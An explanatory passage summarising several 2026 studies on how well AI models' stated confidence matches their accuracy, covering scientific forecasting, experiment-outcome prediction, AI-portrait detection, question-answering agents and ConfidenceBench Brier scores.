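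Scientific predictions can test calibration under shift because the outcomes can lie outside the training data. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests six models. GPT-5.4 and a Claude model were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but all six were overconfident when they predicted dates or answered yes-or-no questions. The question format changed along with the task, so the cause of the difference is unclear. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of experiments, and their stated confidence did not separate right predictions from wrong ones. Human experts' ratings of how predictable each experiment was better indicated where the models would succeed.

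Newer models are sometimes much better calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares models tested in June 2026 with the leading models of July. Most of the June models were overconfident, by as much as 29 points, while GPT-5.6-sol, one of the July leaders, had a gap of 0.1 points between confidence and accuracy. The two groups also differ in developer and accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a newer version.

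The same model's calibration can be very different on another task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests models as question-answering agents. GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time, and the gap stayed about the same when the evidence was harder to find. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and became mildly overconfident in the harder one. Fable 5 was better calibrated overall but lost more calibration under the change, so the two claims about chat models need separate tests.

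The most accurate model does not always give the best probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests 15 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. A human tester who got only 70.5% right scored 0.105, better than nearly all the models. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.
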